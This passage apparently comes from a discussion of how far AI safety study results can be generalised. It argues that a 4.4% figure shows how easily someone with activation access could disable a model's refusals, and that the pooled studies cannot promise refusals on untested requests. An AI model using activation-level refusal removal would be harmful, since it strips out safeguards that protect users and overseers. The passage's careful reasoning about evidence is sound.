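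Stating the scope prevents invalid combinations, but it doesn't provide the evidence a wider claim would need. A developer can use the 4.4% figure as it stands to show how easily someone with access to a model's activations could disable its refusals on requests like these. But even a careful combination of the studies in the file can't support a promise that the unaltered model will refuse a request nobody has tried, because that promise goes beyond the scope of every study.
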